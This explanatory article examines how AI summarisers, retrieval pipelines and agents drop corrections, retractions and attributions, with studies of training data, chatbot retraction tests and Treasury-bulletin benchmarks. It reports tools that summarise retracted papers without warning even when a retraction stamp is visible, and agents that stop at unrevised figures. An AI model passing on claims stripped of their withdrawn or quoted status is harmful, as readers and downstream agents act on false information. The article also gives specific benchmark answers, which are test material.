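# How AI summarisers mishandle corrections, retractions and quoted claims, and how this misleads the agents that rely on them

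## What a summary should do with a withdrawn or quoted claim

People, and increasingly other AI systems, read summaries written by language models in place of reports, articles and meeting records. A summary has to leave out most of its source, and sometimes it keeps a claim but drops the words showing that the author has since withdrawn it or was quoting someone else. A reader who has only the summary may then rely on a withdrawn figure, or credit the author with an estimate that the author merely quoted.

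### An invented example

In an invented example, a company publishes a report in March whose author puts the cost of a computer outage at 40 million euros. In April the author publishes a note withdrawing that figure, because it includes 26 million that the company had already booked against an earlier outage. The correct figure is 14 million. The author also quotes a consultancy's forecast that outages will cost the company 90 million euros next year, but does not accept it because it assumes far more outages than the company has ever had.

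Suppose a model receives both documents and a request for a short summary. Here are three bad ones:

- "The outage cost the company 40 million euros." The withdrawn figure survives as if the April note did not exist.
- "The report's author expects outages to cost 90 million euros next year." The forecast is in the report, but it is the consultancy's, and the author rejects it.
- "The report put the cost at 40 million euros, a figure the company has since corrected." This is true and nearly useless. The reader learns that 40 million is wrong, but not whether the real cost was higher or lower.

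A good summary need not be much longer: "The outage cost 14 million euros, not the 40 million first reported, which included costs from an earlier outage. A consultancy forecasts 90 million for next year, but the report's author does not accept that forecast."

### Models, agents and the summaries between them

A summariser, meaning a language model or a system built on one that writes a shorter version of a source, can work only with the text in its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, questioned three AI tools about 300 news, legal and academic documents on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. The collection came to about 923,000 tokens, which fitted in Gemini 2.5 Pro's window of a million. ChatGPT and NotebookLM relied on retrieval, in which software searches the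 collection for passages that look relevant to the question and gives the model only those. With retrieval, a model can receive the page with the 40 million figure without the April note.

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act over many steps. It can search, open files, run other software or send messages, and it chooses each next step based on the results. A long task fills the context window, so many agents replace their working history with a summary (compaction) or turn past interactions into short stored statements (memory consolidation). Agents also read each other's work. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-examined experiments in which a planner, a booking agent and a travel advisor prepared a trip together. In one arrangement, each agent received everything the other two wrote.

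In the outage case, one agent might summarise the two documents and a second might draft next year's budget from the summary. The second is a downstream agent, which acts on the summary without having read the source. If the summary gives 90 million as the author's own forecast, the downstream agent may well set 90 million aside, and nothing in its context window contains a reason not to.

### Content, holder and status

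Three questions are enough to describe any claim in the example. What is the claim (its content)? Whose claim is it (its holder, who may not be the document's author)? And does the source assert it, doubt it, correct it or no longer stand by it at the time of reading (its status)? For someone reading in May, the answers are these:

| Content | Holder | Status in May |
|---|---|---|
| The outage cost 40 million euros | The report's author | The author withdrew it in April |
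| The outage cost 14 million euros | The report's author | The author asserts it |
| Outages will cost 90 million euros next year | The consultancy | The consultancy asserts it; the report's author does not accept it |

The last row needs two entries under status because the same claim can have a different status for each party. Linguists have a standard way of handling this. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) analyses the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The writer is committed only to the company having said this and takes no position on whether it is true, while the company presents it as true. A summary that reads "Trurit is phasing out legacy routers" wrongly attributes the company's commitment to the writer. In the outage report, the two positions are further apart because the author rejects the forecast.

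Status also depends on the date. A March summary that gives the cost as 40 million was correct when the model wrote it but went out of date in April.

*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tests a similar format for AI memory, a record with four labelled fields: the claim, its source, how certain it is, and the date as of which it held. Kwon gives each its own field because developers tune memory systems to save tokens and still return the right answer, which rewards dropping words that don't carry the answer, including hedges, attributions and dates. These are easy to drop in English because they are optional. Kwon notes that the grammar of many other languages requires speakers to mark whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone.

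*Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (Miracle, Georgiou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a company-wide store in which every interpretation of the evidence has a current status of proposed, accepted, contested, retracted or superseded. The aim is to prevent what organisation theorists call uncertainty absorption, where a conclusion is passed on without the evidence and doubts needed to judge whether it still holds.

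Naming who made a claim may not be enough to protect an agent that relies on the summary. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a study of agents that act on stored memories, reports that agents responded to how confidently a claim was worded and paid little attention to who had said it. They acted the same way whether the claim had a source, no source or a forged authority behind it. On that evidence, a summary that says "a consultancy forecasts 90 million" also needs to keep the words "the author does not accept that forecast".

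### Why a status error differs from an invented fact

A summary contains a status error when it gives a claim's content correctly but is wrong about the claim's status or who holds it. The first two bad summaries of the outage report contain status errors. The one that mentions a correction but omits the new figure does not, strictly speaking, because it gets the claim's status right.

If the model had written that the outage cost 55 million euros, a reader could search both documents and not find that number. But 40 million does appear, in a plain sentence by the report's own author. Every word of the misleading summary is in the source, so a check that looks for each statement somewhere in the source will pass it.

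Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, gives a case with worse consequences. Somebody tells an agent that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and the memory system stores the statement that Alice was elevated to administrator status on a particular date. A later step reads the stored line and grants Alice access that she never had. By Kwon's account nothing here was a hallucination, the usual term for content that a model makes up. The claim survived and the fact that it was hearsay did not, and a metric for factual accuracy would score the memory as correct. (Kwon is a little generous to the memory system, since "administrator" goes beyond "promoted", but the lost hearsay would have done damage without it.)

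Older terminology does not settle how to classify such errors. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counts as hallucinated any stretch of a summary that the input document does not support. It separates extrinsic hallucinations, which add information that is not in the source, from intrinsic ones, which misrepresent the source using its own terms, as when one system's summary misdescribed a person in the source with the phrase "Former London mayor". Someone who reads the March report and the April note together could fairly call the 40 million an intrinsic hallucination, while someone who matches sentences one at a time would call it supported. The classification depends on how much of the source the checker considers at once. The same is true of entailment scoring, where a program tests whether the source implies each sentence, and of an LLM judge, a language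 model that checks another model's output.

A different problem arises when the summariser never received the note. A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) instructs raters to ignore whether the source document is correct or trustworthy. A summary of the March report alone that gives 40 million is faithful by that standard, but it still misleads anyone who reads it in May.

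In the TikTok study, Hagar and colleagues found at least one hallucination in 12 of 40 answers. In most of these, the tools added unsupported descriptions of the documents or turned attributed opinions into general statements, rather than making up names or numbers. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing was reported as an uncontested fact about TikTok. One person annotated the answers, which covered a single topic, and the tools date from the summer of 2025, so the study is better evidence of what kinds of errors the tools make than of how often they make them now.

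### Corrections, retractions and other changes of status

Scholarly publishing has the most settled vocabulary for claims that change status, and most of it fits a company report as well.

A correction replaces an earlier statement with a different one, as the April note does. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Corrections and Version Control* reserves corrections for errors of fact that somebody should have caught at publication, which excludes matters of debate and later developments in the science. If a rival consultancy now put the cost of the outage at 20 million, that would be a disagreement with the author's 14 million, and a summariser would be wrong to treat the newer number as the current one. Journals also name corrections according to who made the mistake. Cambridge University Press' *Corrections, retractions and removals for journals* uses "corrigendum"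 for an author's error and "erratum" for the journal's or publisher's.

A retraction withdraws a claim or a whole paper, with or without a replacement. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a recommended practice from a standards body, describes retraction as a way to alert readers to work so flawed that they cannot rely on its findings. If the author had withdrawn the 40 million figure without replacing it, the right summary would be that the company currently has no figure for the cost. Retractions and corrections can overlap, since ICMJE allows journals to retract a paper and republish a changed version when an honest miscalculation has altered the conclusions but the underlying science appears valid.

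The notice is the text, banner or database entry that announces any of this. Its quality limits what a summariser can do, because a summariser can't supply a reason that the notice lacks. Nancy Chescheir, who chairs the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), complained in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that some notices state only that the journal has retracted the paper.

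An expression of concern casts doubt on a claim without withdrawing it. According to Retraction Watch, COPE advises editors to issue one when the concerns are serious and credible enough to warn readers but there is too little information to choose between a correction and a retraction. The paper may later be corrected, retracted or left unchanged, or the concern may never be resolved. A summary should therefore say that the claim is in doubt and give the date of the expression of concern, but should not describe the claim as withdrawn.

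A superseded document, which a later document has replaced, may contain no false statements, because a new edition often repeats most of the old one. ICMJE asks journals to keep every earlier version and to mark it prominently as out of date. A summariser that finds two versions should take its claims from the newer one, but it should not assume that the author has withdrawn everything the newer one omits.

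No one issues a notice to withdraw a claim that a report only quotes. The 90 million was never the author's figure, so the only evidence of its standing is the wording around it in the report.

All of these labels except the superseded document can apply to single claims, and one paper often needs several. Rodrigues is an example. The first version, from June 2026, reported that hallucination rates rose from 0.492 to 0.658 when agents in a team saw all of each other's outputs, and called this contamination, the spread of a wrong value from agent to agent. The second version withdraws that interpretation because the LLM judge may have counted an agent's accurate report of a teammate's mistake as the agent's own mistake. An independent re-run reproduced both rates, so only their interpretation is withdrawn. The correction note also lists one claim as contradicted, another as not withdrawn,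 and several as not re-tested, including a 58% reduction in calls to the model. A summary that said "Rodrigues retracted the paper" would lose these distinctions. One that said "hallucinations rose to 0.658 through contamination" would give the correct rate but make a status error by presenting the withdrawn interpretation as current.

### When to leave a withdrawn claim out

A summary can often leave out the old figure. Someone who asks what the outage cost, and who has never heard of the 40 million, needs only the answer "14 million euros". Miracle and colleagues' store leaves retracted and superseded claims out of search results by default. Contested claims stay available, but anyone who uses one must see the conflict. The default is reasonable there because the store keeps the old claims on file. A summary that circulates on its own has no such record attached, so leaving out the old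 claim can do its reader more harm.

A summary should mention a withdrawal when the old figure is still in use. A finance director who has 40 million in a spreadsheet and then receives a summary that gives only 14 million cannot tell which number is later. A summary should also mention the withdrawal when it repeats anything that depends on the withdrawn claim. If the March report recommended a 30-million-euro backup system because of the 40 million loss, a summary that repeats the recommendation without the withdrawal is misleading, even if it gives neither figure for the loss. If the author withdrew a claim without replacing it, the summary should report the withdrawal because that is the new information.

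*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) includes a checklist for judging summaries of conversations. It covers whether each statement is attributed to the person who made it and whether tentative remarks stay tentative. A model that reviewed the list added checks that the summary gives the final version of a figure, not one later withdrawn, that no omission makes the remaining text misleading, and that quoted material does not appear as the speaker's own position. These checks are sensible, but after the review the share of good summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 54.9%. The model also tightened other checks in the same round, so the new ones may not have caused the drop. Even so, the result is a warning against failing every summary that omits a withdrawal.

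People acknowledge the retraction in only about 5% of citations to retracted papers, according to Bakker (2025) in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*. Wikipedia's editors have sometimes done better. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) describes citations that editors repaired by stating the retraction in the article's main text, where readers see the finding and its withdrawal together.

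Mentioning a withdrawn figure in a summary is risky because the next reader can reuse it. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) scores a false claim's presence, endorsement and rejection separately, and points out that an article that does not endorse a claim can still supply the details a later writer needs to repeat it. A sensible precaution is to put the withdrawal in the same sentence as the figure, as in "not the 40 million first reported", so that a later summariser cannot lose the withdrawal and keep the figure just by cutting a sentence.

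## Corrections that never reach the model

A summariser can report a withdrawal alongside the withdrawn figure only if it has received both. Often it has received only the figure, because publishers tend to announce corrections outside the text they correct, for example in a separate notice, a later issue or a banner on a web page. A copy of the text can therefore lack the correction, whether that copy is part of a model's training data, a PDF on somebody's laptop, a plain-text version of a web page, or a passage that search software has extracted from a longer document.

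### Training data that hold only the first version

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, called the training cutoff, so anything published later is missing from its training data. A correction published years before the cutoff can also be missing if the developers collected the original but not the correction notice.

In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) measured this for European Union laws, the technical standards for the internet known as RFCs, and scientific papers. The EU publishes corrections to its laws, called corrigenda, in its Official Journal. A corrigendum gives the replacement wording but leaves the original publication unchanged. The RFC editor publishes lists of verified errata, and scientific journals retract papers.

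For EU law, Gracia took corrections (corrigenda) to the French, Italian or English version of an act and searched for the faulty passage in EurlexResources, a public dataset for training legal language models. Gracia could distinguish the faulty wording from the corrected wording in 2,082 cases, about 70% of those where the dataset had the act. In 1,989 of these cases (95.5%), the dataset had the faulty wording. Gracia also checked three files with about 337,000 documents and found no corrigenda, so the dataset's builders seem to have collected the acts without their corrections.

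Many of the corrections are trivial, but in a random sample of 100, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Without scope, the most debatable category, the number falls to 20. In the French version of one directive still in force, the faulty text requires people to keep certain records for at least one year, but the correct period is two years.

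Gracia found some of the same errors on ordinary websites. FineWeb-2, a very large collection of web pages, has copies of at least 124 of the 1,764 faulty EU passages that Gracia searched for, and 113 of the 124 turned up outside the EU's own sites. In a sample of a related English collection, 60 of 2,321 verified errors in internet standards were still in circulation on pages that the collectors had saved more than a month after someone reported the error. The corrected text appeared on a later page for only two of the 60. (The count depends heavily on which date marks the correction. Under a stricter rule it drops from 60 to two, mostly because a migration in 2019 updated the dates of many old records.)

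Gracia searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of academic papers used to train some open models. The collection contained about 12,200 of them, roughly one in three, and the share was closer to half in health and biology. In a sample of 145 confirmed matches, Gracia found no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection for 79%.

Gracia wrote down the method for each step in advance and then reported where it went wrong, so the weak points are easy to find. Six quality controls failed:

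- The first check of the EU-law search confirmed only 24 of 30 cases. Gracia changed the search rule after seeing this, and a new sample gave 30 out of 30. The 95.5% figure depends on the changed rule.
- An attempt to estimate how widely the EU errors circulate on the web failed twice. The 124 is therefore a count of confirmed copies and a minimum.
- The matching of retracted papers passed in 25 of 30 cases, which was below the bar. Gracia kept the rule and tested it on 150 more, of which 145 were right.
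- Two attempts to study how later papers cite retracted ones also failed, one of them because peS2o contains almost no reference lists.

An AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did all the reading and judging, and other sessions of the same model checked its work. Gracia had planned for a lawyer to review the severity ratings but used ChatGPT and Gemini instead. The only human reviewer was a law student, who looked at the legal examples and a few model answers. Gracia calls this the study's main limit, and also discloses co-founding a company that develops enterprise knowledge tools. The judgement that 46 in 100 corrections are serious depends most on the AI reader. The finding that the legal dataset lacks corrections depends on it least, because anyone can repeat the text search.

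### Retracted papers with sound findings

Not all of the 12,200 retracted papers report false findings. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) lists the main causes of retraction as plagiarism, duplicate publication, ethical violations, misconduct and mistakes. Misconduct and mistakes leave a finding without reliable evidence. But a plagiarised or duplicated paper may contain a sound result that readers should cite from another source, and a study that broke the rules on consent may still have accurate data. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that whether a model should repeat accurate findings from such a study is a policy decision for its designers.

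Gracia gives a rough breakdown of the reasons for retraction. Of the notices for retracted papers in peS2o, 27% mention errors or unreliable results, 22% a paper mill (a business that sells fake papers) or manipulated peer review, 17% duplicated or manipulated images, 11% plagiarism, 10% duplicate publication, and 7% falsified or fabricated data. A notice can give several reasons, so these figures overlap.

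A tool should tell the reader about the retraction in all of these cases, and ideally give the reason. But most tests of AI tools count every retracted paper that a tool uses without a warning, so they measure how often tools fail to mention a retraction rather than how often they tell users something false.

### What models answer without looking anything up

A model that has read the first version of a text but not the correction can be expected to repeat the error. Gracia wrote 59 questions whose answers differ between the faulty and the corrected text of an EU law, and put them to five models without supplying any documents. Most of the 295 answers gave neither version, and only one stated that the model did not know. Of the 127 answers that gave one or the other, 57 (45%) gave the faulty version. The uncertainty is large (31% to 60%) because the models tended to get the same questions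 wrong. For example, all five answered that a particular test for plastics in contact with food was optional, although the corrected law makes it mandatory.

The models produced the faulty version 45% of the time, which is close to chance, so they seem to have been unable to tell which version applied rather than to have preferred the faulty one. Gracia tested this by showing the models both passages and asking which was correct. They chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, and naming the law made no difference. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second.

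Gracia then labelled each passage with its date and whether it came from the original act or a corrigendum. With these labels, the four larger models chose correctly in 99% to 100% of cases, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, in 65%. Gracia concedes that this version of the test is easy, since the label nearly gives away the answer, and real documents seldom set out the two versions so neatly. Still, the result suggests that the larger models can use information about a claim's status, and that they lacked it when the passages were unlabelled.

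Gracia could not show that the faulty datasets caused the faulty answers. If they had, a legal model trained on a collection that includes EurlexResources should have favoured the faulty wording more often than the general model it was built from. The legal model favoured it in 53.0% of pairs, and the general model in 54.6%. None of the five models that answered the questions was among the strongest available when Gracia ran the test in October 2026. They also had no search tools, which many people's assistants now have.

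Thelwall and colleagues (2025) chose 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, reasoning that a model would be most likely to know about famous cases. Most had been retracted. The rest included papers with corrections or expressions of concern, and a few that critics had challenged but the publisher had not acted on. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini each paper's title and abstract and asked it 30 times to rate the quality of the research. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores.

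Asking a model to rate quality only indirectly tests what it has learned about retractions. The researchers therefore also took 61 claims from retracted papers, leaving out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical reasons, and asked the model ten times whether each claim was true. It answered yes or otherwise positively two-thirds of the time. At least one claim that received a positive answer had been known to be false for more than a decade.

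This study used the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, which is very old by now. Its training data ended in October 2023, so that data could not have included the most recent retractions in the sample.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, ruled out that explanation. Thelwall took the 161 papers from the same set that journals had retracted before October 2023 and asked three newer models, running offline without web search, whether each had been retracted. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25 and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19, so they missed 82%, 84% and 88%. All three models date from 2025 and have successors.

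The wording of the prompt may have made the models look worse than they were. The models were told to answer about the article "from its title and abstract", and many of the wrong answers said that the supplied text gave no sign of a retraction. A model that followed the instruction literally would have had no reason to use anything it remembered. But when a model did report a retraction, the details were often wrong. Gemma 3 correctly reported the retraction of a well-known superconductivity paper but gave data fabrication as a reason, which is not what the journal's notice says.

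False alarms were rare when Thelwall ran the same test on about 34,000 papers from eight journals, nearly all of them unretracted. Given the full text, the models wrongly reported a retraction 55 times, answered correctly almost 49,000 times, and gave no usable answer nearly as often. Three of the papers had in fact been retracted, and their titles began with "RETRACTED:". The models spotted this in eight of nine attempts, doing far better with the notice in front of them than when they had to remember it.

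Removing a retracted claim from a model after training is difficult. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried to make two small open models forget 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, trained each model to forget the answers to one set, and then tested it on both. With one common method, OLMo's accuracy fell from 88% to 45% on the questions used in training, but only from 85% to 78% on the other set, so it had mostly lost the answers to particular questions while keeping the claims. A different method made Llama forget the answers to both sets, but its score on a general knowledge test fell from 65% to 51%.

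### Saved PDFs and lost formatting

A model that reads a document instead of relying on memory can still miss a correction if it gets an old copy. When a journal retracts a paper, it can update its own web page within minutes, but it cannot change the PDFs that people have already downloaded.

MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes what happened when librarians at the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre looked up a paper on tamoxifen and breast cancer that a journal had retracted in May 2025. The publisher's page had a bold red banner, and the medical database PubMed showed a large warning. But the research assistant SciSpace offered what appeared to be the original PDF, with no watermark or retraction notice. When the librarians asked SciSpace's chatbot whether the paper had been retracted, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the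 paper," which was true of the copy it had.

Users can create the same problem by uploading an old file. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, uploaded a retracted paper to several tools and asked for a summary. One version of the PDF had no sign of the retraction apart from a small "Check for updates" button, which leads to the paper's current record if a person clicks on it. Google's NotebookLM, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all summarised it without a warning. (o3 could search the web but did not look.)

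Tay then uploaded a version with "RETRACTED" stamped across the pages. The tools still gave no warning, and they often missed the stamp unless Tay asked directly whether the paper was retracted. This failure is somewhat different, because if a model reports the stamp when asked, it had access to the word and left it out of the summary.

Formatting can also disappear before the model reads anything. Many systems first convert a page or PDF into plain text, which doesn't preserve colour, position or strikethrough. Suppose the company in the outage example edits its March report online by striking through "40" and typing "14" after it. The correction is obvious on screen, but a converter that drops the strikethrough produces "The outage cost 40 14 million euros." If the author instead strikes through the whole sentence and adds a corrected one at the bottom of the page, the original sentence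 appears in the plain text as an ordinary statement that the outage cost 40 million euros.

Software that prepares web pages for a model can also remove a retraction banner, because the banner sits in the same part of the page as the menus, advertisements and cookie notices that the software often strips out. A watermark may survive as stray words. In the Memorial Sloan Kettering test, the plain-text view in Elicit, another research tool, had the word "RETRACTED" scattered through the body of the paper, but Elicit's summary did not mention the retraction.

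Converting tables to text can also lose corrections, because publishers often mark a figure as preliminary or revised in a footnote or column heading. *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on decades of US Treasury financial bulletins and found that even the best conversion software it tried sometimes shifted rows and columns or lost footnotes and subheadings. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a later test on similar records, began after an audit of seven OfficeQA Pro questions. For one of them, no agent could have reached the official answer from the converted text.

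### How retrieval separates a claim from its correction

Retrieval software usually splits documents into chunks before anyone searches them. To find the chunks that match a question, it typically turns the question and every chunk into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the texts are about similar things.

Suppose the company's software splits the March report and the April note into short pieces, including these five:

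| Piece | Document | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A | March report | The outage cost the company 40 million euros in lost sales and repairs. |
| B | March report | A consultancy forecasts that outages will cost the company 90 million euros next year. |
| C | April note | We withdraw the figure in section 3 of our report. |
| D | April note | It included 26 million euros already booked against an earlier outage. |
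| E | April note | The correct figure is 14 million euros. |

An employee asks, "How much did the outage cost?" Pieces A and B are about outages and their cost, so they are likely to rank highest. Piece E has the right answer but mentions neither an outage nor a cost. If the software returns two pieces, the model probably gets A and B and answers "40 million euros", which agrees with everything it received.

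Returning a third piece might make things worse. Piece D mentions an outage and a sum of money, so it may well be the next one returned. The model would then have a reference to 26 million euros with nothing to show what "it" was. The model might ignore the sentence, or it might report that the company had two outages, which cost 40 million and 26 million euros.

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example of context lost when software splits a document. The document says that a travel company introduced an online booking platform. The software cuts the text just after that sentence, so the next piece begins with "The launch of this user-friendly platform". That piece comes from the right document but doesn't show what kind of platform it was. One remedy is to split documents at paragraphs and section headings, which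 keeps dependent sentences together.

That would help with the April note, because a single piece made of C, D and E would contain the withdrawal, the reason and the new figure, and would be more likely to match the question. But splitting the March report differently cannot attach the April note to it, because they are separate documents. The author could do more by writing a note that makes sense by itself, such as "The outage that we reported in March cost 14 million euros, not 40 million." This matches the employee's question about as well as piece A does.

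*Iterate Until Retrieved* (2026) applies the same idea to company knowledge bases. When users report a wrong answer, the system writes the correction as a separate document, usually with a title and one to three sentences. The document has to contain the corrected fact, because saying only that an earlier answer was wrong would not help anyone. The system does not edit the original documents, partly because changing one sentence can spoil a longer set of instructions. But the old text remains searchable, so a question may bring up both versions, and the model has to choose between them.

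To replace the old text when a document changes, the software must split the document again and compute new embeddings for every piece that is different. If all pieces have the same length, one extra sentence near the top shifts every later boundary, so text that nobody edited ends up in new pieces. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (Bian, 2026) measured this on successive versions of 116 articles. With fixed-size pieces, the software had to reprocess 57% to 68% of the text. Two methods that choose boundaries according to the content reduced this to between 38% and 56%, with almost no change in search quality. An operator who saves money by updating the index once a month may leave a withdrawn claim in it for weeks.

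### Revised figures in the Treasury's archive

Statistics offices often publish an early estimate and revise it later without issuing a notice. The new number appears in a later table, and the old bulletin stays in the archive uncorrected.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues built OfficeQA Pro from about 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins going back to 1939. Its 133 questions come with instructions to use the latest revised value unless a question specifies otherwise. The agents frequently failed to do this because they tended to stop at the first plausible number they found. When the researchers tried to force them to check for revisions, the agents often searched repeatedly until their context windows filled up, and then lost track of results they had already confirmed.

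The study shows that errors from missed revisions are common, but it does not give their share of all errors. The best agent working from the original PDFs, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, answered 48% of the questions correctly. Newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.6.

A newer model made the same mistake, but was also able to fix it. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) traces how GPT-5.6 Sol handled an OfficeQA Pro question about holdings in euros at the end of 2000. The answer is the sum of two differences. The figures in the 2001 bulletins give differences of 5,283 and 37,304, which add up to the model's answer of 42,587 million euros. By March 2002, the Treasury had revised two of the underlying figures, which changes the first difference to 6,870 and the total to 44,174.

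The model gave the wrong answer in two set-ups. One of them then cleared the conversation and asked the model to review the answer as an independent checker, with only the task and the files. This time the model looked at later bulletins, found the revision and corrected the total. The correct number had been in the archive from the start, but the model found it only when asked to review the answer. This result comes from a single question.

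Checking a later issue of a publication does not always reveal an error. In one question from *TreasuryQA Bench*, a printed subtotal for 1979 is about 10,000 dollars too low, and an agent can discover this only by recalculating it from the other figures in the account. An agent that trusts the subtotal calculates an increase of 9.13% instead of 9.11%.

### Tests of chatbots and literature tools

Commercial tools combine several of these weaknesses. They may rely on the model's memory, a stored copy of a paper, a search index, or all three, and users rarely know which.

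The broadest comparison is by Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. They chose 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted as of May 2025, and tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. For each paper they asked for:

1. an overview of the topic, based on the paper's keywords
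2. relevant articles on the topic
3. a summary of the paper
4. whether the paper was retracted
5. why it was retracted

The researchers asked every question twice. A tool counted as handling a paper correctly only if it answered all five questions correctly, and vague warnings such as "controversial" counted as wrong answers.

| Tool | Papers handled correctly (of 15) | Papers included in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) | Answers whose rating changed on repetition (of 75) |
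|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The three tools at the bottom are the ones designed for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that these tools search databases that are updated too rarely, though the researchers could not establish the cause. The scoring may also have counted against the tools, because one that answers only from the text of papers, as SciSpace's chatbot did at Memorial Sloan Kettering, will usually fail when asked why a journal retracted a paper.

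The column on topic overviews is hard to interpret because a tool did well if it left the retracted paper out, whether it had detected the retraction or had never found the paper. In a later comparison, the tools found unretracted papers up to 90% of the time, but the researchers were using newer versions by then. With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little. The models are also old now (Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5).

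Some chatbots make the opposite mistake and report retractions that never happened. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers and asked which had been retracted. The list included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else, and 50 of his papers that had not been retracted. The rest were by other people called J. Boldt.

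On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5% of those by the other Boldts. Part of the difference may be due to the chatbots treating a notorious author's name as evidence against a particular paper. That might also explain why these false alarms were so much more common than in Thelwall's offline test, where the prompt left out authors' names. When Metze's team queried seven of the chatbots again three months later, some answers had become vaguer, describing papers as "worth double-checking". Metze considers such answers useless in practice.

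AI tools are also more likely to report a retraction if it is well known, as Tay found by comparing two papers. The first was a widely discussed study of mentorship in science. Elicit, Ai2 ScholarQA and the "deep research" modes of several chatbots mentioned its retraction, while SciSpace, scite assistant, Undermind and Primo Research Assistant summarised the study without mentioning it. The second paper's retraction drew only one blog post and one brief online comment, and Ai2 ScholarQA missed it. Tay thinks the tool had picked up the first retraction from other articles that discussed it, and there were none for the second.

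OpenAI's and Gemini's deep research modes still found the second retraction, because they searched the open web and came across the blog post. Undermind, which had failed on the famous paper, succeeded on the obscure one. Its records included the word "RETRACTED" in the second paper's title but not in the first's. Three other tools rarely returned the second paper, possibly because they rank retracted papers lower, although Tay could not confirm this.

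Some companies have changed their products in response to such results. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports a test that used questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. In June 2025, Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and in August it cited only five. Labenbacher and colleagues tested the July version, so their results may not reflect this change. Elicit told the magazine that it removes papers that the research catalogue OpenAlex marks as retracted. Ai2 said its tool did not detect retractions automatically, and Perplexity said it had never claimed to be completely accurate.

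Better data will not be enough if the warning gets lost between the search results and the written answer. Tay found that scite assistant and Primo could summarise a paper without a warning even when their search results correctly marked it as retracted. Tay advises developers to leave retracted papers out of searches by default. For cases where a user does need one, Tay recommends giving the model the retraction notice along with the paper, and having ordinary software, not the model, add the word "retracted" to each citation of it.

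## What models do with a correction they have read

A model can go wrong in three ways even when both the March report and the April note are in its context window. It can write a summary that gives the 40 million figure and leaves out the withdrawal. It can take the correction into account but still favour the old figure. Or it can drop conclusions that the correction does not affect. In Gracia's test, larger models nearly always picked the corrected passage when labels showed which one it was, but most real documents are labelled less clearly.

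### Keeping the claim and dropping the correction

Suppose a summariser includes the 40 million figure in 60% of its summaries and the withdrawal in 50% (both numbers are invented). If the two choices are independent, the figure appears without the withdrawal in 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 30% of summaries, so half of the summaries that mention the figure give no sign that it is wrong. Shorter summaries raise that share. If both rates fall to 30%, only 21% of summaries give the figure alone, but that is 70% of the summaries that mention it.

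Whether a summary includes the figure and whether it includes the withdrawal are probably not independent. A model that connects the two may put them in one sentence or leave both out. But when space is short, it may include one and drop the other, especially if the April note reads like an administrative detail. The table shows how much this dependence matters. In every column, 60% of summaries include the figure and 50% include the withdrawal.

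| The summary includes | Independent choices | Usually kept together | Competing for space |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure and the withdrawal | 30% | 48% | 15% |
| Only the figure | 30% | 12% | 45% |
| Only the withdrawal | 20% | 2% | 35% |
| Neither | 20% | 38% | 5% |

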